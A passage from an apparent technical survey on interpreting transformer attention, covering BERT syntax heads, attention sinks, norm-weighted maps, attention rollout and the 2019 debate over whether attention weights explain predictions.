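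Htut and colleagues also looked for a head whose map contains a whole parse. They extracted the best-fitting tree from each head's weights. Although they gave the procedure the correct root of each sentence, the trees were only slightly better than a chain that links each word to its neighbour. Htut and colleagues concluded that BERT has some specialist heads but no generalist one.

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but more training, and it does better on a wide range of tasks. Htut and colleagues found, however, that its best head for direct objects scored 69.3 percent, compared with 86.4 for BERT's, and its best head for determiners scored 74.4 percent, compared with 96.3. A better model can thus have heads that match grammar less well. They suggest that attention weights may not reveal much of the grammar these models are known to learn.

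### The best of many heads

Choosing the best of many heads inflates a match in two ways, the first of which is luck. Suppose all 144 heads have a true accuracy of 40 percent on some relation, and the test set contains 50 examples of it. Each head's measured accuracy will then have a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the heads' errors are independent, the highest score will average about 58 percent, even though all the heads are equally accurate. With 5,000 examples, it would average only about 42 percent. Luck therefore matters mainly for rare relations, and a researcher can remove its effect by choosing the head on one set of sentences and reporting its accuracy on another.

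The second is variety, which more data does not remove. A trained model has heads that attend one token back, one token forward, to punctuation, to repeated words and so on. Given enough different patterns, one of them will fit almost any relation fairly well for reasons unrelated to it.

The model with random weights controls for the effect of picking the best of many heads. It also has 384 heads, and Htut and colleagues picked the best of them too, but it scored below 17 percent on all five relations in the table. Searching through many arbitrary maps is evidently not enough to produce the high scores. The fixed offset is a harder baseline to beat because it represents the simplest pattern that training does produce.

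Even a head that clearly beats every fixed offset may not be following grammar. A head that attends from a determiner to the next noun would find the right parent in "the big red apple", and no single offset could do this for noun phrases of different lengths. Such a head would need only parts of speech and word order, not a parse. The 94.3 percent for determiners is compatible with this rule. To distinguish the rule from parsing, a researcher would need sentences in which the next noun is not the determiner's parent, such as "the apple-sized stone" if the model splits "apple" off as a separate word.

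The same problem arises when the ground truth comes from laboratory measurements instead of linguistic annotations. Researchers can train transformers on proteins, which are chains of amino acids, and compare a head's attention with the pairs of amino acids that touch when the chain folds. Neighbours in the chain are always close together, so a head that attends one position back would match many true contacts even if its attention had nothing to do with folding. A fair test would leave out pairs that are near each other in the chain, then compare how often the remaining pairs the head attends to touch with how often distant pairs touch in general.

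### Five shapes

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, started from the appearance of the maps. They sorted about 400 maps by hand into five shapes:

- vertical stripes, where every token attends to the same few tokens
- a diagonal, where each token attends to its neighbours
- a mixture of stripes and diagonal
- blocks, where tokens attend within their own sentence of a pair
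- "heterogeneous" maps, which vary with the input and have no fixed structure.

They then trained an image classifier on these examples and used it to label maps from versions of BERT tuned for seven language tasks. The same shapes recurred across heads and tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues expected heterogeneous maps, which have no fixed shape, to be the most likely to reflect linguistic structure. The share of these maps ranged from 32 percent for a paraphrase task to 61 percent for a task on duplicate questions. They stress that this share is an upper bound on the proportion of maps that reflect linguistic structure, since a heterogeneous map need not have a linguistic meaning.

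Kovaleva and colleagues also searched for heads that link a word to its semantic roles, such as "sell" to the buyer and the goods. To rule out heads that just attend to neighbouring tokens, they dropped sentences in which the linked words were less than two tokens apart, which left 473 sentences. Two of the 144 heads had average weights of about 0.20 and 0.21 on the annotated links, above the 99th percentile for all heads. But if that percentile is taken over the 144 averages, the top one or two heads will always be above it, even if no head responds to semantic roles. They call their result limited evidence, which seems right.

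Their most useful finding is that nearly all the vertical stripes fell on two tokens with no meaning of their own, the separator and the marker that BERT places at the start of every input. The researchers had guessed that the stripes might fall on nouns, verbs or negations, depending on the task.

### Attention sinks

Clark and colleagues had also found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separators. Their texts had up to 128 tokens, including two separators, so attention spread evenly across the tokens would have given the two separators about one sixty-fourth of the total.

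Clark and colleagues proposed that a head attends to separators when its function does not apply to the current token. In the head that links objects to verbs, for example, words that are not nouns mostly attended to the separator. They also computed how sensitive BERT's training loss was to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to separators becomes high, small changes to that attention would barely affect the loss. Another explanation is that separators collect a summary of the text for other tokens to read, but Clark and colleagues doubted this because separators attended almost entirely to separators and so had little chance to gather a summary.

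Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found the same behaviour in models that generate text, where the attention goes to the first few tokens, and named it an *attention sink*. They came across it while trying to save memory. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and they tried keeping only the most recent ones. They tested this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

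| Stored tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158.07 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The model needed the first four tokens, but it made little difference which tokens they were, so Xiao and colleagues concluded that their position matters more than their meaning.

One explanation for heavy attention to the first tokens is that the softmax makes a query's weights sum to 1, so a head must attend to something even when no token matches. The first tokens are convenient targets because every later token can attend to them.

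To see how a sink works as a default, suppose the first token has a scaled score of 7 and 100 other tokens each score 0. The first token receives 0.92 of the attention, and if its value vector is very small, the head writes almost nothing. If one of the other tokens now matches the query and scores 10, it receives 0.95, and the head writes that token's value. If the first token is removed and no token matches, each of the 100 receives 0.01 instead of 0.0008. The head then writes the average of their values, at about twelve times the strength it had before. If this happens in most heads at once, it would explain why the model fails. The failure therefore doesn't show that the model was drawing information from the first token.

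Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, confirmed parts of this picture. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's keys and values have much smaller norms than those of other tokens, but its keys point in nearly the same direction as most queries, so it still gets a high score. When Gu and colleagues trained small models whose heads each had an extra slot with a trained key and a value fixed at zero, the sink moved from the first token to the slot, and the models performed about as well as before. Unlike an ordinary key bias, the slot competes with the tokens for attention, so it doesn't cancel in the softmax.

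Gu and colleagues also trained models in which a sigmoid function computes each weight separately, so a query's weights need not sum to 1. These models had almost no sinks. Dividing the weights by their total brought the sinks back. In models with a billion parameters, removing the softmax reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45 percent to about 2 percent, while the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. The requirement that weights sum to 1 is therefore at least part of what causes sinks.

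*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks help a model by limiting how much its attention layers mix information between positions. After many layers of mixing, the vectors at different positions can become too similar to be useful. A head that attends to a sink adds almost nothing to these vectors, so it limits the mixing. If so, sinks should be stronger in models that are larger or trained on longer texts. Small models that Barbero and colleagues trained on passages of 128 tokens had essentially no sinks, and models trained on longer passages had many.

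They also changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, from "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to other positions. It spread much further when they left out the special token that normally begins the text. This evidence is weakened by the possibility that the model works badly without that token. In their own small models trained with a fixed first token, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The results on training length don't have this problem.

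The accounts are compatible. The softmax explains why a head with nothing to do must still put its attention somewhere, and mixing explains why a deep model benefits from having many such heads. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that these models need sinks, based on tasks where a model should respond only to a trigger. Gu and colleagues' sigmoid models suggest that this need depends on the softmax.

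Barbero and colleagues show a head of this trigger-dependent kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. The value vector is shortest at the first token and longest at the apostrophe. Averaging this head's maps over ordinary text would show only a stripe on the first token and hide the attention to apostrophes, which appears to be the head's only function.

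### How common sinks are, and models without them

The published share of heads with an attention sink depends on what counts as a sink. Gu and colleagues count a head if it gives the first token an average weight above 0.3 on texts of 64 tokens. By this measure, 99 percent of the heads in Llama 3 8B have a sink, as do 97 percent in Mistral 7B and 77 percent in GPT2-XL. Barbero and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 models and find a sink in 46 percent of the heads in the 8B model, 73 percent in the 70B and 78 percent in the 405B. The two 8B Llama models are similar, so the difference between 99 and 46 percent probably comes mostly from the threshold and the prompts.

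These models date from 2024 or earlier, but sinks occur in more than one family. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and reports sinks in language models of several designs, in models that combine text and images, and in vision models, where they fall on background patches. Sinks also occur in diffusion language models, which produce text by filling in many positions over repeated steps. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that these sinks move or vanish between steps and that masking the largest ones does little harm.

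Several designs reduce attention sinks by giving heads another way to add almost nothing to the output. One adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax. This has the same effect as adding an imaginary token whose key and value are zero, so the weights on real tokens can all be close to zero. Xiao and colleagues found that this helped only partly. A small model trained this way still needed some of its first tokens as sinks, whereas one trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text needed only that token.

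Su and colleagues count gated attention among the more recent approaches. It multiplies a head's output by a number computed from the input. When that number is near zero, the head contributes almost nothing, whatever its attention map looks like. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Qiu and colleagues that adds such gates during the original training to eliminate sinks and improve performance. In that paper's experiments, adding gates to two existing Qwen3 models by fine-tuning gave worse results than the paper's own method, which acts outside the attention layer.

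Gates make attention maps look cleaner but no safer to interpret. In an ordinary model, a head that is idle on a text usually attends to the sink, so a reader can tell from the map that it is idle. In a gated model, an idle head could have a sharp, meaningful-looking map while the gate multiplies the head's output by 0.01, so the reader needs the gate's value as well as the map.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) argues that similar-looking sinks can come from different computations. Some positions, such as the extra "register" tokens in vision models, attract attention but also carry information that other positions use. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many heads with sinks seem to be redundant, although removing the first token can badly damage a model. A stripe on the first token is a good reason to suspect that a head is idle on that text, but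 confirming this requires checking the size of the head's output.

### Multiplying weights by the size of what they move

Norm-based analysis makes this check for every token. Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer-specific Interpretability*, list it among the methods that try to improve on raw attention weights, and credit it to a 2020 paper by Kobayashi and colleagues called *Attention Is Not Only a Weight*. Instead of the weight a_ij, the map shows the length of the vector that the head actually adds from position j:

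```
contribution of j to i = a_ij × ‖W_OV x_j‖
```

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, measured here after multiplying by the output matrix, so the arbitrary coordinates of the values don't affect it.

Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and the word "senator" a weight of 0.1, and the transformed value has length 0.1 at the first token and 2 at "senator". The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and "senator" contributes one of length 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The first token looks nine times as important on the attention map, but the vector from "senator" is more than twice as long.

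This correction can change what a survey finds. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) sorted maps weighted by length into Kovaleva and colleagues' five shapes. Less weight fell on the special tokens, and some maps that had looked like stripes with a diagonal became plain diagonals. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) repeated the exercise using Brunner and colleagues' effective attention, which drops weight that has no effect. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) also repeated it, using gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the vector at a position.

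| Measure | Stripes | Diagonals | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × length | fewer | more | fewer |
| Effective attention | fewer | more | more |
| Contribution of input tokens | fade | fade | remain, in early layers |

All three corrections weaken the stripes, which supports the view that attention to separators moves little information. Their results differ for the other shapes, partly because the first two measure what one head takes from the positions it attends to, while the third traces information back through all the earlier layers to the original tokens. A diagonal can fade under the third measure because the vectors near the current position already contain information from elsewhere in the text.

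The shape of a map is also a poor guide to whether the head matters. *When BERT Plays the Lottery* looked at the heads that most consistently survived pruning for different tasks. Survival had almost no correlation with having a heterogeneous map, the shape that Kovaleva and colleagues thought most likely to be linguistic (0.015 for raw attention and 0.025 for attention weighted by length).

Length also has limits as a measure of importance. If two tokens contribute vectors of length 0.2 in opposite directions, the vectors cancel out, although both tokens look important on the map. Like Elhage and colleagues' value-weighted maps, length doesn't show whether a later layer uses the vector. A contribution of length 0.2 may be large or negligible, depending on the length of the residual stream vector it is added to.

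### Following attention through several layers

A single map covers one layer, so it cannot show that "resigned" received information about "senator" through "Ohio". Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, is meant to trace such routes by multiplying maps across layers. It first averages the maps of all the heads in each layer. The residual stream also carries each position's own vector through the layer, so rollout mixes the averaged map in equal parts with a map in which every position attends only to itself. It then multiplies the resulting maps from the first layer to the last.

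Suppose the first layer's averaged map gives a weight of 0.5 from "Ohio" to "senator", and the second layer's gives 0.6 from "resigned" to "Ohio". The mixing step halves these to 0.25 and 0.3, and their product, 0.075, is the credit that "senator" receives at "resigned" through "Ohio". Rollout adds up the credit over all possible routes.

Rollout is simple to compute, but it makes strong assumptions. It averages the heads as if they were interchangeable, although one may write a vector a hundred times as long as another. Its half-and-half mixture assumes that attention and the residual stream contribute equally at every position in every layer. It also treats attention weights as contributions, which is the error that norm-based analysis corrects. If every head in a layer gives the first token a weight of 0.9, rollout credits that token with 0.45 for the layer, even when its values are close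 to zero and so the heads move almost nothing from it.

Mohebbi and colleagues list several later methods that account for other parts of the model, including the length of the value vectors. Rollout leaves out the MLP layers, so if the MLP after the first attention layer erased the information about "senator" from the vector at "Ohio", the credit would still be 0.075.

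## The dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions

Researchers have also used attention maps to explain individual predictions. They coloured each word of a text by its attention weight and took the darkest words as the reason for the model's decision. In 2019, several groups tested this practice, and their results started a long dispute.

The dispute is over whether the attention weights for one prediction on one text show how much each input token mattered to that prediction. This is a narrower question than what a head does. Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative and gives most of its attention to the word "waste". The usual explanation is that "waste" was largely responsible, and most readers would find that convincing.

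Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, yet the highlights would never reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgements of an explanation measure only its plausibility. Their worst case is a judge who trusts a prediction that a defendant will reoffend because its explanation is plausible, even though it is unfaithful.

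### Rankings that disagree and weights that can move

Most of the models in the dispute were recurrent classifiers, not transformers. They usually encoded the text with a BiLSTM, which reads it in both directions and produces one vector per token, called a hidden state. Each hidden state can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight, and the last layer predicts the label from the weighted average.

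Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained models with attention on ten datasets for text classification, question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention were a faithful explanation, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different attention weights should produce different predictions.

They used two other measures, the gradient and leave-one-out. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out removes the word and records how far the output moves. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70 percent of pairs and disagree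 on 30 percent. The table gives average correlations with attention, as ranges where they differ between classes.

| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, no mixing between words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
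| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The last column is for a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. Attention agreed with the gradient much more closely with this encoder, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the recurrent encoder.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that long texts contain many irrelevant words, whose arbitrary ranking could lower τ even if attention picked out the important words correctly. But the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and on nearly every dataset these two measures agreed considerably better with each other than either did with attention.

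To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states and changed only the weights. In one negative review, the model attended mostly to "waste" and gave an output of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Randomly shuffling the weights moved the output by a median of 0.006. They also searched for *adversarial* weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For this review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the output. For many texts in their datasets, the search found weights almost as different from the originals as their measure allows.

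The main exception was the positive class in the diabetes task, where a few words are nearly enough to determine the diagnosis. Moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

A recurrent encoder can make a prediction insensitive to attention. Suppose the last layer turns each hidden state into a number, averages the numbers using the attention weights, and converts the average into the probability that a review is positive. Without a recurrent encoder, the layer might assign −8 to "waste" and 0 to every other word. If "waste" receives half of the attention, the average is −4 and the probability is 0.02. Moving all the attention to other words raises the probability to 0.5. Now suppose a recurrent encoder has spread the effect of "waste" over the text, so that the layer assigns −4 to every hidden state. The probability is then 0.02 whatever the weights are, which is a special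 case of different attention maps giving identical outputs.

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a guide to the dispute, describes later work that supports this account. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) added a training objective that makes a recurrent model's hidden states less alike, and reported that the resulting attention weights were more faithful.

### Removing the largest weights

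Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding standard to attention. They tested only whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of whether those vectors still represent the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. The classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten classes. In their main models, the final attention layer weighs sentences rather than words.

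Removing the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, and most exceptions were near ties. So attention weights carry some information about importance. But the difference between the two effects was often close to zero, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In 84 to 90 percent of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Serrano and Smith point out that a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic, so if a classifier uses all of them, removing any one may not change its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests of this kind assume the parts of a text contribute independently, which is not true when the parts are redundant.

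A second experiment avoids most of this problem by comparing attention with other rankings on the same texts. Serrano and Smith removed items from each ranking, starting at the top, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Attention usually did better than a random order, but often worse than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention did on more than half of the texts. In all 16, it beat attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it lost on.

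The gradient has an advantage in this test because the test changes attention weights and the gradient measures how the decision responds to such changes. The gradient also depends on what the attended vector contains, which the attention weight alone does not show. The experiment supports Serrano and Smith's conclusion, which requires only that attention often misses a smaller set of items that would change the decision. They do not claim that the gradient ranking is the best possible.

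The encoder again made a large difference. In models with a recurrent encoder and attention over words, decisions often changed only after a large part of the attended items had been removed. Decisions changed sooner when the encoder combined each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and sooner still with no encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

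### The reply, and its four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but rejected their argument from alternative weights. Their main objection is that Jain and Wallace overwrote the attention weights separately for every text, without showing that any trained model would compute the new ones. In a trained model, the attention layer calculates its weights from the hidden states, and its parameters are trained together with the rest of the network.

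This procedure also leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the weights. A film review in their data has 179 tokens on average and the output is a single number, so, as expected, many sets of 179 weights give nearly the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that people offer attention as *an* explanation, not the only one, so finding another does not make the first false. Jain and Wallace had also mentioned that several explanations might be valid, and that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights. Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted to know how much attention maps vary between ordinary training runs before treating a difference as large.

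They proposed four tests and applied them to BiLSTM models on datasets from the original study. The first test replaces the learned weights with uniform ones and retrains the model. If the retrained model performs equally well, the task does not need attention, and they see little point in using attention to explain the model's predictions. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, with 1 being a perfect score.

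| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter considered SST borderline and dropped the two news datasets from the other tests. One of the two, 20 Newsgroups, had given Jain and Wallace their lowest correlations.

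The second test compared the attention maps of eight models that differed only in their random starting weights. On SST, the maps were surprisingly similar. On the diabetes dataset, the maps for negative cases varied considerably even without adversarial training, so the very different adversarial weights for those cases are less impressive.

The third test takes attention weights from a trained BiLSTM and freezes them inside a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights identify useful words, they should help the simpler model. The table compares the BiLSTM's weights with uniform weights, with weights that the simpler model learns itself, and with weights from the adversary in the fourth test.

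| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simpler model did better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The BiLSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task and are not arbitrary.

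The fourth test responds to the objection about detachment by training a complete adversarial model whose own attention layer computes the alternative weights. Training minimises

```
loss = TVD(adversary's output, original output)
       − λ · KL(adversary's attention ‖ original attention)
```

TVD, or total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities. For two classes, it is the size of the change in either class's probability. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of weights differs from another. The first term keeps the predictions close to the original model's, the second pushes the attention weights away from the original's, and λ sets the balance between them.

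Wiegreffe and Pinter found such an adversary for each of the four datasets. Each adversary's F1 score was within 0.01 of the original model's, and its attention weights differed from the original's by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of at least 0.4. This divergence is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap.

How much further the attention could move without hurting performance depended on the dataset. On SST, the difference could rise to 0.65 with almost no loss, but on diabetes, pushing it to 0.69 reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.643. The curves for most datasets support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the original method of overwriting weights greatly exaggerated the effect.

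### Which arguments survive

Only a weak form of the correlation argument holds, though both sides accepted the argument at first. Bibal and colleagues report that Neely and colleagues (2021) compared several explanation methods and found only slight agreement among them, with or without attention. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods is a poor test. If two rankings are meant to measure the same kind of importance but disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Jain and Wallace themselves warn against treating gradients as the truth.

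The objection about detachment holds for adversarial weights, because finding other weights that give the same output does not show that any model would use them. The objection is weaker against shuffling. If a prediction stays the same under a hundred random reassignments of the weights, then the trained model's prediction didn't depend on which words received them, even if the model would not produce the shuffled weights itself.

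The trained adversaries answer the objection, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say their existence should give pause to anyone who expects attention to provide the one faithful account of a prediction. The adversaries' failure in the third test supports the same conclusion. On IMDB, the adversary used in that test scored 0.905 as a complete model, but the simpler model scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, compared with 0.863 with uniform weights. The adversary therefore classifies reviews well even though its attention map is misleading about which words are important. It probably gets its information from hidden states that already combine many words. Ordinary training evidently gives more informative maps, but the architecture doesn't guarantee them.

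The third test shows that the words a map highlights help with the task, but not that the BiLSTM relied on them. A map that highlights "waste" could help the simpler model even if the BiLSTM would have made the same prediction with its attention on other words.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions about what faithfulness requires. Jain and Wallace's search depends on the assumption that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, so an explanation should not change while the decision stays the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary relies more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Both assumptions are doubtful. Transformers trained on bracket languages can solve the same task with very different attention maps, and an adversary's unusual map might faithfully reflect an unusual computation. A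 pair of models with different maps and equal predictions is therefore a reason for caution about using attention as an explanation, but it does not prove that either map is unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the model. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and kind of input. The evidence from 2019 suggests that attention explains predictions fairly well when a few words decide the answer or when the encoder does not mix information between words, and badly when a recurrent encoder has spread the relevant information over a long text.

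### How the answer depends on the task

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argue in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* that text classification was the wrong task for testing whether attention weights explain predictions. A recurrent classifier that reads one text has no second text or changing state to supply a query, so it scores every hidden state against the same trained vector. Vashishth and colleagues show that the attention layer then has nearly the form of a gate, which scales each hidden state up or down according to that state's own content. They conclude that these weights are not really attention and do not reflect the model's reasoning.

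The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a gate that lets one word through and blocks another could be a good explanation of a prediction. Stronger evidence comes from Vashishth and colleagues, who changed the weights in different tasks. The table gives percentage accuracy, except in the last row, which gives a translation score. "Afterwards" means they changed the weights in a model already trained with ordinary attention.

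| Task | Ordinary attention | Trained with uniform weights | Uniform weights afterwards | Shuffled weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST film reviews | 83.4 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 81.7 |
| IMDB film reviews | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Translation, English and German (Multi30k) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

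The IMDB row complicates Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test because it shows that a model can rely on attention even when the task hardly requires it. A model trained with uniform weights scores only 0.8 points lower, so attention is hardly necessary for the task. But imposing uniform weights on a model that learned to use attention lowers its score by 6.3 points, so that model did depend on its weights to some extent.

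Performance drops sharply when the task involves two texts or translation. For SNLI, though, much of the drop comes from the model's design. The final classifier receives only a weighted average of the first sentence's hidden states, and the second sentence influences that average only through the attention weights. With uniform weights, the classifier has no information about the second sentence, and its accuracy falls to about a third, the same as guessing among three answers.

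The collapse shows that these models depend on their attention layer, but not that the words with the largest weights are the most important. In Jain and Wallace's results, attention agreed with the gradient no better on SNLI than on film reviews, and worse on the CNN questions. Attention is easier to defend as an explanation in these tasks because changing the weights changes the answer, but the ranking of individual words still has to be tested separately.

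Vashishth and colleagues also asked people to judge whether the three most heavily weighted words in each of 200 examples were relevant to the prediction, and Bibal and colleagues report that the judges agreed closely with one another. These judgments are evidence about plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) showed how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ, since developers can make a model's attention mislead people about what the model relies on.

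### Methods designed to measure the importance of words

Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that input saliency methods, which assign a score to every input token, are a more direct way than attention to find out which input words mattered to a prediction. They point out that researchers often evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients, and ask why they don't use the gradients in the first place.

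How sensitive a model's output is to a word differs from how much the word contributed to that output. Suppose a linear model has one input with a value of 0.1 and a coefficient of 5, and another with a value of 3 and a coefficient of 1. The output is more sensitive to the first input, which has a gradient of 5 compared with 1, but the second contributes more, 3 compared with 0.5. The gradient measures sensitivity, and multiplying it by the input estimates the contribution.

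The same gradient can also be close to zero when an input matters, if the output has already levelled off. *Integrated gradients* deals with this by averaging the gradient over many steps from a neutral baseline, such as a vector of zeros, to the real input. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Other methods pass credit backwards through the network layer by layer, or remove words and measure the effect on the output.

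Saliency methods usually follow the whole computation from the input words to the prediction, whereas attention weights describe one step, where the vectors may already contain information from other words. Attention takes slightly less computation to obtain, but many saliency methods need only one backward pass through the model, and a basic gradient takes one line of code. Bastings and Filippova cite a 2019 study by Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods matched words better than attention did even in translation, where researchers first used attention maps to see which words correspond.

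Saliency methods also have problems. Deleting a word can create a text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the text is strange rather than because the word was important. Some methods give unreliable results. Scoring each word separately also reveals little about how the model combined the words. Bastings and Filippova therefore claim only that saliency methods suit the narrow question better than attention weights do. They still consider the role of attention in a model a good subject for research.

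Bibal and colleagues reply that it would still be useful if attention, which a model learns anyway, also explained its predictions. They describe several attempts to train attention to do this, including methods that guide it with people's own highlights. However, attention trained to match people's highlights is plausible by design, and researchers would still need to check that it is faithful.

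### From one attention layer to many heads

The 2019 experiments do not transfer directly to transformers. They used recurrent classifiers, such as BiLSTMs, in which everything that reached the last layer passed through one weighted average. A transformer has many heads, and its residual stream also carries information past all of them, so no single attention map has the same role. Getting one score per word requires choosing a head or combining the maps, and that choice can change the scores.

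The comparison with a gate doesn't apply to a transformer head either, because the head computes a new query at every position. Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head attention might behave differently, and Bibal and colleagues found that few contributions to the dispute had studied it.

The problem of mixed vectors does carry over to transformers. Their earlier layers mix information from other tokens into each token's vector, much as the recurrent encoder did, and Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) lists it among its reasons for doubting that attention maps are evidence of how a language model relates words.

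The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) applies the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations to attention heads, and concludes that inspecting attention without intervening cannot establish what causes a model's behaviour.

Some recent work continues the older practice. *Robustness is Important* (2025) examines why Llama-3-8B-instruct's predictions from examples in its prompt are so sensitive to changes in the prompt. It averages the attention weights over all 32 heads, finds that they are uneven across the examples, and calls this a "plausible explanation". That wording is suitably cautious, since the comparison is consistent with the explanation but doesn't test it. Attention sinks can also dominate an average over heads.

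Direct tests on current language models give mixed results. *Contribution Weights* (2026) ranks tokens by several measures, removes them, and records the change in perplexity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its own measure, which accounts for both the attention weights and the vectors that attention moves, predicted a token's importance better than raw attention at every removal rate and in every model and dataset tested. This extends the case for norm-based analysis to language models that generate text. Raw attention may still be informative, even though it is not the best available ranking.

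Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, report a result more favourable to attention-based explanations. They score input tokens by how consistently they receive the maximum attention across layers, and find this about as faithful as more complex methods, with 22 percent less GPU memory and 30 percent less time. The two findings are compatible, because combining many layers may remove much of what makes a single attention map misleading.

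*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases in which a language model follows an instruction not to use a certain word with cases in which it uses the word anyway. Averaged over heads and layers, "Do not" received 0.006 of the attention in both outcomes, and the forbidden word in the instruction received 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. The averaged map therefore doesn't explain why the model failed. A few heads could still behave differently in the two cases, since opposite changes would cancel in the average.

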